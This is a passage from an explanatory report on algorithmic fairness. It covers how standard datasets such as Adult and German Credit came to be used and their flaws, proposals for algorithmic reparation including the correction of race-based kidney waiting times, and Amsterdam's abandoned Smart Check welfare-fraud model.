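| FAccT | 12% | 32% | 28% | 22% |

FAccT's figure for 2018 is based on only 16 papers. Its share fell from 2019 to 2021, and the share at AIES halved between 2018 and 2021. Across both conferences, the proportion of papers that discussed unequal effects in depth or as their main subject rose from 12% to 37%. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that the whole field persistently ignores society.

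However, the rating is only loosely related to whether a paper considers history. AIES covers AI ethics in general, so a paper there could ignore unequal effects because its subject has little to do with discrimination. A paper could also rate highly by analysing unequal error rates at length without discussing their causes.

Birhane and colleagues came closer to the question of causes when they examined how papers used ProPublica's COMPAS data. Many papers mentioned the investigation briefly before turning to how to make predictions of reoffending fairer. They did not discuss who had collected the data or whether a better score might still harm the people it was used on. A paper by Fogliato and colleagues on racial bias in arrest records was among the exceptions. The team gave no count for this part of the review, so it does not establish how common the pattern is.

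### Software engineers and practitioners

Software engineers have their own literature on fairness, in which they treat unfair results much like other defects in a program. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 of these studies. Seventy-five were about finding bias, 56 about reducing it and 21 about explaining it, with some counted more than once. Only six dealt with problem definition, the stage when a team decides what to predict. Even the 21 explanatory studies may not have involved history, because that category included work on why a particular model gave biased results.

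*Fairness Across Fields* compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, while 23 of the 25 human-sciences papers treated it as shaped by history and power. Part of this contrast comes from how the papers were selected. The engineering reviews had to discuss definitions of fairness, while the human-sciences search was for papers on the social effects of algorithms and critiques of engineers' methods. Some of the engineering reviews acknowledged that technical methods cannot reach the root causes of discrimination.

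People who build AI systems can know about those causes and still be unable to act on them. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed AI practitioners, one of whom said, "When you feed a system human history, you're also feeding it human prejudice." But a consultant said that ethical checks slowed projects and came second to delivery dates, and a data scientist said that staff could point out a bias and still have to deliver the product.

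The dissertation gives the number of participants as nine in some places and ten or eleven in others. They were not a representative group, since Malone-Gawu found some of them through other participants' recommendations. They describe lacking time and authority more than knowledge, and a course on the history of discrimination would not give them time or authority.

University teaching can separate knowledge from practice in a similar way. Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, recall a data science assignment that required students to remove unusual patients from a set of medical records before predicting insurance risk. The assignment included a discussion question about the people they had removed, but it then continued with the reduced dataset, and an automatic grader left no room to object. This is three researchers' account of one course, so it cannot show how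 common such teaching is.

### How the Adult data became a standard test

The choice of datasets provides firmer evidence, because anyone can compare how a paper uses a dataset with what the data record. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) examined 558 articles on fairness from conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. It documented 226 datasets, more than 100 of which appeared in only one article. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

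The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records of people in the United States, with details such as age, education, occupation, race and sex. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared it as a general test for machine learning and donated it to a public repository in 1996. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Fairness researchers began using it in 2009, partly because it included protected attributes.

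Adult's documentation said only that the records came from the "1994 Census database", although the US Census Bureau produces several. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) had to work out which one. A related dataset by Kohavi led them to the Current Population Survey, a household survey the bureau uses for employment statistics. More than 400 of its variables might have corresponded to Adult's columns. They tested these one at a time, keeping a variable only if every record in Adult exactly matched a survey record on that variable and all those already identified. They found exact matches for 13 of 15 columns. By then, more than 300 papers on fairness had used Adult.

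Recovering the original incomes also let them test the $50,000 threshold. In 1994 about 24% of people earned more than that, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A rule that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for everyone would have been right for 76% of the population, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A standard model trained on Adult shows the same pattern, with accuracy of 85% overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. A researcher who did not know about the threshold might conclude that the model served these groups especially well.

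Ding and colleagues then varied the income threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 and applied three debiasing methods. Near $25,000, close to the median income, the methods lost considerably more accuracy in reaching demographic parity than near $50,000. Published conclusions about how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer may therefore depend on a threshold that someone chose in the 1990s for another purpose.

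Predicting income is an odd test of fairness because no institution was deciding anything about these people. A model that predicts equal incomes for men and women doesn't change anyone's pay.

Ding and colleagues released datasets to replace Adult, drawn from a larger census survey and covering every state from 2014 to 2018. They found that the effect of a debiasing method varied greatly from state to state. One of the new tasks keeps the $50,000 threshold so that researchers can substitute it directly for Adult. The new data have clear origins, but Ding and colleagues say they are not trying to study the extent of inequality. A researcher can use the replacement correctly without learning anything about why women earned less.

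### The missing women in German Credit

German Credit describes 1,000 people who borrowed from a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The bank had judged all of them creditworthy, so the data leave out everyone it refused. Whoever assembled the dataset also included a larger share of bad loans than the bank had.

One column combines sex with marital status. The original documentation assigned each code in that column to either men or women. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version, which shows that one code covers women who were married, separated or divorced as well as single men. Nobody can reliably separate the two groups. A researcher who uses this code to identify women and reports that a model treats them fairly has therefore counted some single men as women.

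The documentation had also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of borrowers at a German bank appeared to be German. Anyone who had considered where the data came from might have noticed the error.

In the same year as the correction, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) recommended German Credit for studying gender inequality in lending. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as a protected attribute in this dataset. Some of those researchers may have finished their experiments before they could have heard of the correction, but it was public when their papers appeared.

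Dataset choices also limit which kinds of discrimination researchers study. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments from 142 publications, which used 36 datasets in total. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used these as protected attributes. For 47 experiments, the reviewers had too little published information to make even an educated guess about which protected attributes had been used. Researchers also commonly dropped small minorities or merged them into an "other" group, often because their method needed exactly two groups.

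### Tracing where a dataset came from

One proposed remedy is to write a dataset's history before relying on it. In *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), Denton and colleagues call this a genealogy, which covers how and why people created the dataset, whose values influenced what they collected, and the conditions they worked under. In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Jo and Gebru want AI researchers to learn from archivists, who usually work from a mission statement and a written collection policy. Archivists have to decide what belongs in a collection, and justify the decision, before gathering it. Jo and Gebru also point to community archives, in which people help collect and describe records about themselves.

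A genealogy of the COMPAS data would begin with ProPublica's journalists, who combined court, jail and prison records from one Florida county to audit one company's scores. It would include Northpointe's objection that the data lack several factors its tool considered. It would also include the problems that the data do not clearly show who was detained before trial and that they identify defendants so plainly that anyone could link them to their criminal records. These facts matter less for an audit than for testing new ways of predicting reoffending, which is how many researchers have since used the data. Fabris and colleagues cite Bao and colleagues, who advise against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods at all.

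Evidence that such records change what researchers do is limited and mixed. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal first released in 2018, offers a form with more than 50 questions about a dataset's purpose, contents and collection, but a completed form helps only if people read it. The clearest favourable case is *Representation Fidelity* (2026), which chose German Credit after considering the flaws that Fabris and colleagues had documented. It checks whether records match people's descriptions of themselves, and it concluded that the data's age and excess of bad loans mattered less for that purpose than they would for credit scoring. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also uses German Credit but compares age groups, which avoids the problem with sex, though the documentation may not have prompted that choice.

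Other recent papers show less effect. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes its benchmark datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, as well established and needing no further cleaning for fairness research, although Fabris and colleagues had warned three years earlier that ProPublica's own corrections to the COMPAS data were not enough. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses newer datasets alongside the ones they were meant to replace. Its 36 datasets come from FairGround, a collection built to widen the choice. They include five of Ding and colleagues' replacements for Adult as well as Adult itself, and the corrected German Credit data as well as three versions of the original.

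*Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which introduced FairGround, says that researchers often choose datasets for convenience or popularity. A genealogy of a dataset does little to change how convenient or popular it is. Researchers also have to compare new methods with published results, most of which use the old datasets. Journals and conferences could change this incentive by asking authors to justify their choice of dataset, much as medical journals ask how researchers recruited their patients.

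### Which research the charge fits

Much of the criticism comes from inside the field. FAccT published Hutchinson and Mitchell's history of test fairness, Abdu and colleagues' review of racial categories, and the reviews by Birhane and colleagues and Simson and colleagues. Researchers had cited Blodgett and colleagues' 2020 review more than 1,400 times by 2025, but citing a criticism doesn't necessarily mean acting on it. Ghosh and Wilson identified only three papers in their sample that explicitly referred to the review when defining bias.

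The charge of neglecting history applies best to studies that propose a debiasing method, test it on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, and report a smaller gap. Such studies are prominent in software engineering and common at general machine learning conferences. The charge applies less to work at FAccT, and hardly at all to the research on medical spending and cancer risk described earlier, in which researchers began by asking why the records differed between groups. The evidence on language research is mixed, because work on stereotypes has borrowed from social psychology and Black feminist scholarship while many other papers have borrowed little from such fields. None of these reviews covers companies' internal work, because companies publish too little about it.

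Technical researchers can reply that science depends on a division of labour, and that a paper on a faster algorithm need not retell the history of lending. Fabris and colleagues also point out that common datasets let readers compare methods and reassure them that nobody invented the data to suit an algorithm. This is a good defence of a paper that claims only to have met a mathematical constraint more efficiently, but it does not cover a claim to have reduced discrimination against women at a German bank, which depends on knowing which borrowers were women.

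## Can an algorithm be used to repair past discrimination?

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) propose that designers use algorithms to redress past discrimination by directing jobs, loans and other resources to people whom institutions have denied these resources. The proposal goes further than asking researchers to study more history, as critics who fault fairness research for neglecting it often do. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) develop the proposal at book length and argue that repair should replace fairness as the aim of algorithmic ethics.

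### From fairness to repair

Davis and colleagues argue that most fairness methods assume society broadly rewards merit, so a system will be fair once its designers have removed human prejudice and statistical error. They call this assumption "algorithmic idealism". If society does not work that way, a method that treats groups evenly will preserve their unequal starting positions. Green and Hu made a similar objection to COMPAS, but *Algorithmic Reparation* draws the more radical conclusion that designers should give up on neutrality and deliberately favour people at a disadvantage.

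The proposal takes two ideas from intersectionality: that disadvantages combine, so a correction for "women" can miss Black or disabled women, and that finding a disadvantage creates a duty to act on it. It also takes from reparations the principle that wrongdoers should make material amends. Courts and governments usually require an identifiable wrongdoer, a victim and a link between them. Davis and colleagues drop this requirement because the harms they address are spread across many institutions. They acknowledge that some theorists object to using the word "reparations" this way, and Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about what it means.

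Their hiring example is a tool that Amazon developed in 2014 to rank job applicants without considering their sex. The tool learned from ten years of company records, in which most employees were men, and it gave lower scores to applicants who had attended a women's college. Amazon tried to remove the clues to sex, but the tool kept using others, and the company retired it. A reparative designer would instead record gender, raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and adjust further for race, age and disability. The designer might also lower scores for features associated with white men. If none of this were feasible, the company should not use machine learning to hire. For a risk tool like COMPAS, the designer would require a higher score before labelling a Black defendant high risk, and would adjust scores to account for heavier policing.

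*Algorithmic Reparation* does not say how large these adjustments should be. Sometimes the size can be calculated from the facts. In History 1, described earlier, police were twice as likely to record an offender in group B as one in group A, so halving B's recorded rate would make the two comparable. No such figure exists for hiring, because nobody knows how many women Amazon would have employed if schools, universities and the company itself had treated them equally.

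Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, read US court decisions about public contracts as requiring a correction to match the size of the past discrimination. Technologists could estimate a specific form of discrimination and use the estimate to set the adjustment. They point out that an employer who did not know what caused a gap in hiring might simply give each group a different threshold.

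### The price of a reversed loan decision

In *Beyond Fairness*, Lohia and colleagues (2022) quantify a repair for US housing discrimination. They first look for a lasting effect of the 1930s redlining maps, and find that homes in the lowest-graded neighbourhoods were worth less than those in other neighbourhoods nearby throughout 1940 to 2016. They treat the maps as evidence of how officials and estate agents saw an area, and acknowledge that differences missing from the old records could explain part of the gap.

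They then calculate what it would cost to get today's Black applicants a prime loan, which they define as one with an interest rate less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark.

1. They trained a model on public records of US mortgage decisions from 2020 to predict who would get a prime loan. It did not use race or sex.
2. They picked out the Black applicants whom the model refused.
3. For each one, they looked for a change that would reverse the refusal. The applicant could borrow a smaller share of the home's value or spend a smaller share of their income on debt.
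4. They converted that change into money.

Suppose someone wants to borrow $85,000 to buy a $100,000 home, and the model would approve the loan if it covered only 80% of the home's value. The applicant needs

(0.85 − 0.80) × $100,000 = $5,000

in extra help with the down payment. Help with debt is harder to price, because the records show only what share of income goes on debt payments and not how much the person owes. So and colleagues therefore express it as a monthly amount.

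| | Conventional loans | Federally insured loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants the model refused | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Refusals that money could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Total help with down payments | $891 million | None |
| Average help with a down payment | $41,256 | None |
| Total help with debts, per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Average help with debts, per month | $205 | $578 |

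Federally insured loans require a down payment of only 3.5%, so a larger down payment did not reverse any refusals. For conventional loans, dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 21,600 people needed help with a down payment and about 17,600 needed help with debts, with little overlap between the two groups.

The method can also test an existing policy. Evanston, Illinois, offers $25,000 for housing to Black people who lived in the city between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors did. So and colleagues estimate that in Cook County, which includes Evanston, a payment of that size would reverse the decision for only 27% of Black applicants refused a conventional prime loan, if they put the money towards the down payment. For those refused a federally insured loan, the figure is 67%, if they used the money to pay their debts over two years.

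These estimates leave out credit scores, which the public records do not contain, and people who never applied because they expected a refusal. They also measure what an applicant needs to qualify for a prime loan, rather than what discrimination took from the family. An applicant who just misses the cutoff needs $5,000 however much wealth the family lost, and someone who already qualifies needs nothing, even if their grandparents lost a house to redlining. The 2019 figures cited by So and colleagues put median wealth at $184,000 for white people and $23,000 for Black people, and an average grant of $41,256 would close only part of that gap. They also cite research suggesting that even lump-sum reparations may not close it permanently, because the groups accumulate wealth at different rates.

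The calculation is more useful for planning and checking a policy, which is the main use So and colleagues propose. The lender's rule stays the same, and race determines only who gets public money. *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* (So and D'Ignazio, 2023) later used a predictive model to compare special lending programmes. It found that programmes that select people by race would, if available nationally, be two to three times as effective at closing the racial gap in housing wealth as the other existing kinds.

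### How an equation delayed kidney transplants

US hospitals have carried out one large repair of this kind, for patients whom a medical equation had disadvantaged. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which they usually estimate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Older equations multiplied the estimate for Black patients by a fixed number because Black participants in the developers' studies had better kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level. Doctors then applied this adjustment to every patient they recorded as Black.

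This affected transplants because of a rule set by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which governs the US waiting list. Howell (2023) explains in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* that adults start to accrue waiting time when they register with a GFR of 20 or less, when their GFR falls to 20 after they register, or when they start regular dialysis, whichever comes first. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. The wait averages three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

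Suppose the multiplier is 1.16, about the size used in a common 2009 equation. A white patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and each would have an estimated GFR of 19 without the multiplier.

White patient: 19

Black patient: 19 × 1.16 = 22

Only the white patient qualifies. The Black patient has to wait until the estimate without the multiplier drops to 20 ÷ 1.16, or about 17.2. If both patients lose two points of kidney function a year, the Black patient starts accumulating waiting time about 1.4 years later. If they lose one point a year, the delay is about 2.8 years.

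### Giving back the waiting time

UNOS, which ran the transplant network, records in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* that the network banned race-based equations from 27 July 2022. But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not help Black patients already on the waiting list, who kept their late starting dates.

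The original plan for correcting those dates, OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, only encouraged hospitals to take part, but the final policy required them to. The network's board approved it in December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023. Some accounts give other dates, such as Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, which puts the announcement in December 2023.

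Hospitals had a year to tell all their kidney candidates about the policy and search the records of Black candidates for old test results. If a result showed that someone would have qualified sooner without the multiplier, the hospital had to ask the network to backdate their waiting time. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes a file that listed each hospital's current candidates with "African American/Black" as a recorded race. The repair therefore depended on the same kind of racial record as the original harm, and deleting race from medical files would have made the repair much harder.

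In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published an evaluation of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Using data from January 2022 to June 2025, they compared transplant rates before and after the policy began in January 2023 and estimated whether the rate jumped at that point. HealthDay (2026) reports that the analysis covered 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. Hospitals had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 people, adding a median of 1.7 years per person and about 51,000 years in total.

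The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Among all other candidates, the estimated increase was 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Rates then fell in both groups by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month, so the decline among Black candidates does not suggest that the policy's benefit was fading.

A study like this cannot rule out some other change that helped Black candidates at the same time, but one of its further results makes that less likely. According to ConsultantLive, transplants from deceased donors increased among Black candidates, whether or not they were on dialysis, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. We would expect this pattern if the corrections caused the increase, because living donors usually give a kidney to someone they know, so waiting time makes no difference.

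Each kidney can go to only one person, but the supply was growing, which may explain why nobody else appeared to lose out. By Howell's figures, US hospitals performed 24,435 kidney transplants in the year before the 2022 ban and 26,835 in the year after it. If the supply had been fixed, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among 31% of candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer among the other 69%. Growth could have hidden a small loss to other candidates, and some individuals must have waited longer because a corrected candidate moved ahead of them. The best reply to their complaint is that the error had placed them too high on the waiting list.

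### Whom the correction missed

Jesse Schold found that hospitals corrected only 32% of Black kidney transplant candidates' listings in the first year, as Glasgow (2026) reports in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*.

Some of the others had nothing to gain from a new calculation, because they had started dialysis before the multiplier could affect their starting date. In the year before the ban, 61% of Black people joining the list qualified through dialysis. But the policy required proof, and many of them may have had failing kidneys for years without a blood test to show it.

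*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of the 274 Black patients it counted as eligible at one hospital received extra time. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed. Of the rest, the hospital had already taken 26 off the list, 26 had already had a transplant, and nine had died.

Schold also found that the share of corrected listings varied between hospitals. Some hospitals may have been better at finding old results, and patients with better access to care probably had more results to find. The correction was therefore least likely to help people who had rarely seen a doctor, although they may have suffered most from unequal care. It also could not help people who had never reached the waiting list, perhaps because an inflated estimate had delayed their referral to a specialist.

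Black candidates also face delays unrelated to the equation. In a national study of 98,561 people on the waiting list, *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise* found that 76% of white candidates and 58% of Black candidates received a kidney within five years.

### When can other institutions do the same?

The kidney case was unusually easy to repair. The harm came from a known formula, so anyone could rerun the calculation without the multiplier. Hospitals had dated blood tests for many patients. A single network made the rules for all the country's 232 active kidney programmes and could order them to act. It could also give patients back the waiting time they had lost.

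American General could repay Black policyholders because its predecessors had set higher prices for them in writing. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites a background-check company and its subsidiary, which provided $10.5 million in relief to people affected by inaccurate reports. But a known formula does not guarantee a remedy. The penalties in the St George's program were just as explicit, yet the school later offered places to only three of the people it had rejected.

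The harm from the race-adjusted lung equations would be harder to repair. Doctors can recalculate old results, but the Department of Veterans Affairs, insurers and employers used the equations for different purposes, and no single body could order them all to pay compensation.

No formula can determine what house or savings an applicant would have today without redlining. Someone could estimate an average loss for a neighbourhood, but could not recalculate one family's loss the way a hospital can rerun a blood test. This is a serious problem for algorithmic reparation. The kidney case is good evidence that institutions can correct a specific error and that doing so can help people. But Davis and colleagues developed their proposal for harms with no single responsible party or clear chain of cause and effect, and the kidney case shows little about how to measure or repay those harms.

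### Who would qualify, and would people accept it?

When the designers of a scheme cannot calculate each person's loss, they need another way to decide who qualifies. The national estimate by So and colleagues counts every Black applicant, including those whose families arrived long after redlining ended. Evanston's rule, which depends on where people or their ancestors lived, fits the local history more closely but requires documents that some families will not have. The transplant network examined individual medical records, which made its corrections the most precise but excluded patients without old tests. Institutions could reduce these errors by accepting several kinds of evidence. For instance, the network might have estimated a starting date from the usual rate of kidney decline, though this would have given some people more time than they had lost.

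The choice also affects whether a scheme is legal, because US courts are wary of government decisions that classify people by race. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, think that an algorithm prioritising marginalised groups would probably be illegal in the United States but might be easier to justify under European Union law. The boost to women's scores in the Amazon example would also be hard to reconcile with the 1991 ban on adjusting employment test scores by group. The kidney policy is less open to this objection because it used race to find people who might have been harmed, but gave them extra time only if their own records showed a delay.

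Lima and colleagues mainly studied public opinion, asking 1,193 US residents about an algorithm that helps companies choose whom to interview or helps courts decide whom to release on bail. Some participants read that, when candidates were otherwise similar, the algorithm gave priority to groups that had suffered discrimination. The researchers call this an "affirmative" algorithm. Others read that it favoured historically privileged groups or that it treated all groups equally, and a control group read nothing about whom it favoured.

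Participants preferred equal treatment in both settings. For hiring, they rated the affirmative algorithm below equal treatment but above the one that favoured privileged groups. For bail, they rated it about as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups. Liberals trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm more than conservatives did, and participants who were not white rated the affirmative bail algorithm more highly than white participants did.

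The researchers also tested whether reading about past discrimination would change people's minds. Before describing the algorithm, they gave some participants two paragraphs explaining that certain groups had long faced discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, but this had no significant effect on their ratings. Opposition also doesn't seem to come mainly from ignorance, since 82% of participants named racial minorities when asked which groups had been marginalised. This result is a reason to doubt the view, which critics of fairness research sometimes imply, that remembering the history would settle what to do about it.

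The experiment is a limited guide to policy. The participants came from an online panel and leaned slightly liberal, and the paragraphs named no group or specific event. No version described an institution correcting its own documented mistake, as the transplant network did. People who object to favouring a group might still accept restoring 1.7 years of waiting time to a patient who can show that they lost it because of an equation. Lima and colleagues suggest that personal stories of discrimination might persuade people more than general statements.

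### What usually happens after an AI system causes harm

Even when a specific system has caused the harm, the people affected rarely receive compensation. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents in a public database of harms involving AI and automation, which covers privacy, safety and faked images as well as discrimination. Those responsible made a public statement in 51% of cases, provided compensation in 6%, changed the system's design in 11%, and permanently withdrew a product or feature in 4%. The researchers class the public statements as "acknowledgment", although some were denials or justifications.

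Xiao and colleagues used a language model to classify the incidents, and its classifications matched those of human coders on 87% of the actions they checked. Most of the information came from news reports, which could miss private settlements, so the true rate of compensation may be higher. The figures also include cases still in court. But these problems don't easily explain such a large gap between statements and payments. The kidney correction was also exceptional because the network ordered it without waiting for each patient to complain.

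### Repair through new data

Another approach is to have better data made by the people whom existing systems have neglected, and to pay them for the work. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) examines Tattle, an Indian organisation that makes datasets for detecting online abuse. Social media companies have many users in India but little expertise in how abuse works in Indian languages. Tattle worked with journalists, social workers, activists and others who had experienced such abuse or helped its victims. Together they built a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, and a separate set of Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models.

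The contributors not only filled in the categories but also changed them. They pointed out that some insults aimed at women also demean sex work, and suggested adding "profession" as a label. For the safety test, they wanted the category "sex-related crimes" to focus on sexual violence instead. An engineer who received the finished categories and checked the error rate for each would have had no reason to make either change.

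For the safety test, Tattle paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. Because the material was distressing, it limited sessions to 90 minutes a week and offered counselling. At this cost, funders were unlikely to pay for a larger dataset produced the same way. One former contributor thought even this hourly rate was too low and declined to take part.

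This is a weaker form of repair than the kidney correction. It may protect people from future abuse, but it does not compensate anyone for the years in which platforms failed to remove it. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues also describe an unresolved dispute over who should control the results. Tattle considered whether to charge social media companies for the slur list, refuse to share it with them, or give it away to companies that had long ignored the problem. Most contributors leaned towards giving it away if that would help even slightly, and said Tattle should decide. One argued for keeping more control over the data.

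## When do critics say a system should not be built, and who should decide?

Supporters of algorithmic reparation want institutions to change how they make decisions. Other critics first ask whether an institution should make those decisions at all, or use a model to make them. Reporters have documented one case in enough detail to compare these critics' answers. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and the city followed most of the available advice on fairness.

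### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which presents a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors by having a model do the first screening.

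Its staff knew that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. To measure fairness, the city chose the false positive share:

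false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

The false positive rate used in equalised odds has a smaller denominator because it counts only people who did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
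|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, but non-Dutch applicants did worse on the other measures. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

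The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. The gap almost disappeared. However, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting made this difference larger.

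In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. The system flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

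The results do not prove that a welfare model must be unfair. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports therefore thinks the threshold for flagging someone was too low, which the city could easily have corrected.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, though the pilot was small. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of everyone, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gap.

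### Start with the policy

Welfare recipients had objected before the city ran any of these tests. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the developers to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council told the city to end the experiment, which it said affected people's fundamental rights. The council thought the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, if caseworkers flag 7% of applications, at least four in seven of those they flag are not fraudulent.

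Council member Anke van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with different problems. Benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, recipients had to document every change in their circumstances, and officials treated them with distrust.

A fairness measure cannot assess these complaints, but they fit the method that Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls "substantive algorithmic fairness". It has three steps:

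1. Ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. If so, look for reforms that would reduce the disparity itself or the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision.
3. Only then ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

If the answer to both questions in step 1 is no, Green thinks the usual fairness measures are appropriate.

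Green's main example is pretrial detention, where using even a perfectly accurate risk tool would punish defendants for the effects of discrimination, as Green and Hu argued about COMPAS. A government could reduce the racial difference in risk by improving education and housing, or by decriminalising some conduct. It could also change what happens to people with high scores. Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Under this approach, a useful algorithm might clear old criminal records automatically.

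For Amsterdam, the method would mean asking why the city investigates so many people before asking how to choose them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. It would use similar data to offer help rather than to decide whom to suspect.

Green acknowledges that the method provides no "precise roadmap". People disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and supporters of standard fairness methods tend to answer no to both questions in step 1. The method can bring the welfare policy up for discussion, but a city that considers its fraud checks reasonable could follow all three steps and still build Smart Check.

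### Who supplies the data, and who gains?

Decolonial critics look at a longer history and a wider group of people. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. It borrows the distinction between a metropole, where power is concentrated, and a periphery, whose people have less say in how they live. Technology companies can resemble metropoles when they extract data from people who have little control over its use.

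Mohamed and colleagues propose that AI researchers examine the assumptions behind their own methods, learn from those they would usually expect to teach, and form political communities with the people technology affects. *AI ethics through a decolonial lens* (2026) applies a similar argument to ethics and warns against uncritically copying Northern frameworks in the Global South.

The approach would change what a company examines before buying training data. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes a Finnish startup that had prisoners label business articles. The startup paid the prison what it would have paid online workers for the same tasks, but it was unclear how much of the money reached the prisoners. An audit of the model's error rates would not reveal this arrangement. A buyer who asked who labeled the data and what they were paid could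 refuse the data or demand better terms for the workers.

Amsterdam trained its model on data from past welfare investigations, and future applicants would have borne the mistakes. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year, though it also hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The decolonial account helps explain why migrants had reason to fear the model, but it would not have predicted the pilot's results, in which Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can oversimplify people's lives.

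### Study the people in charge

Chelsea Barabas has argued for changing both how researchers use data and whom they study. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) say that courts should use data to find out what lowers a person's risk rather than to rank people. Most risk tools rely on regression, which can show that unemployed people are rearrested more often, but finding out whether a job would prevent an arrest requires causal research.

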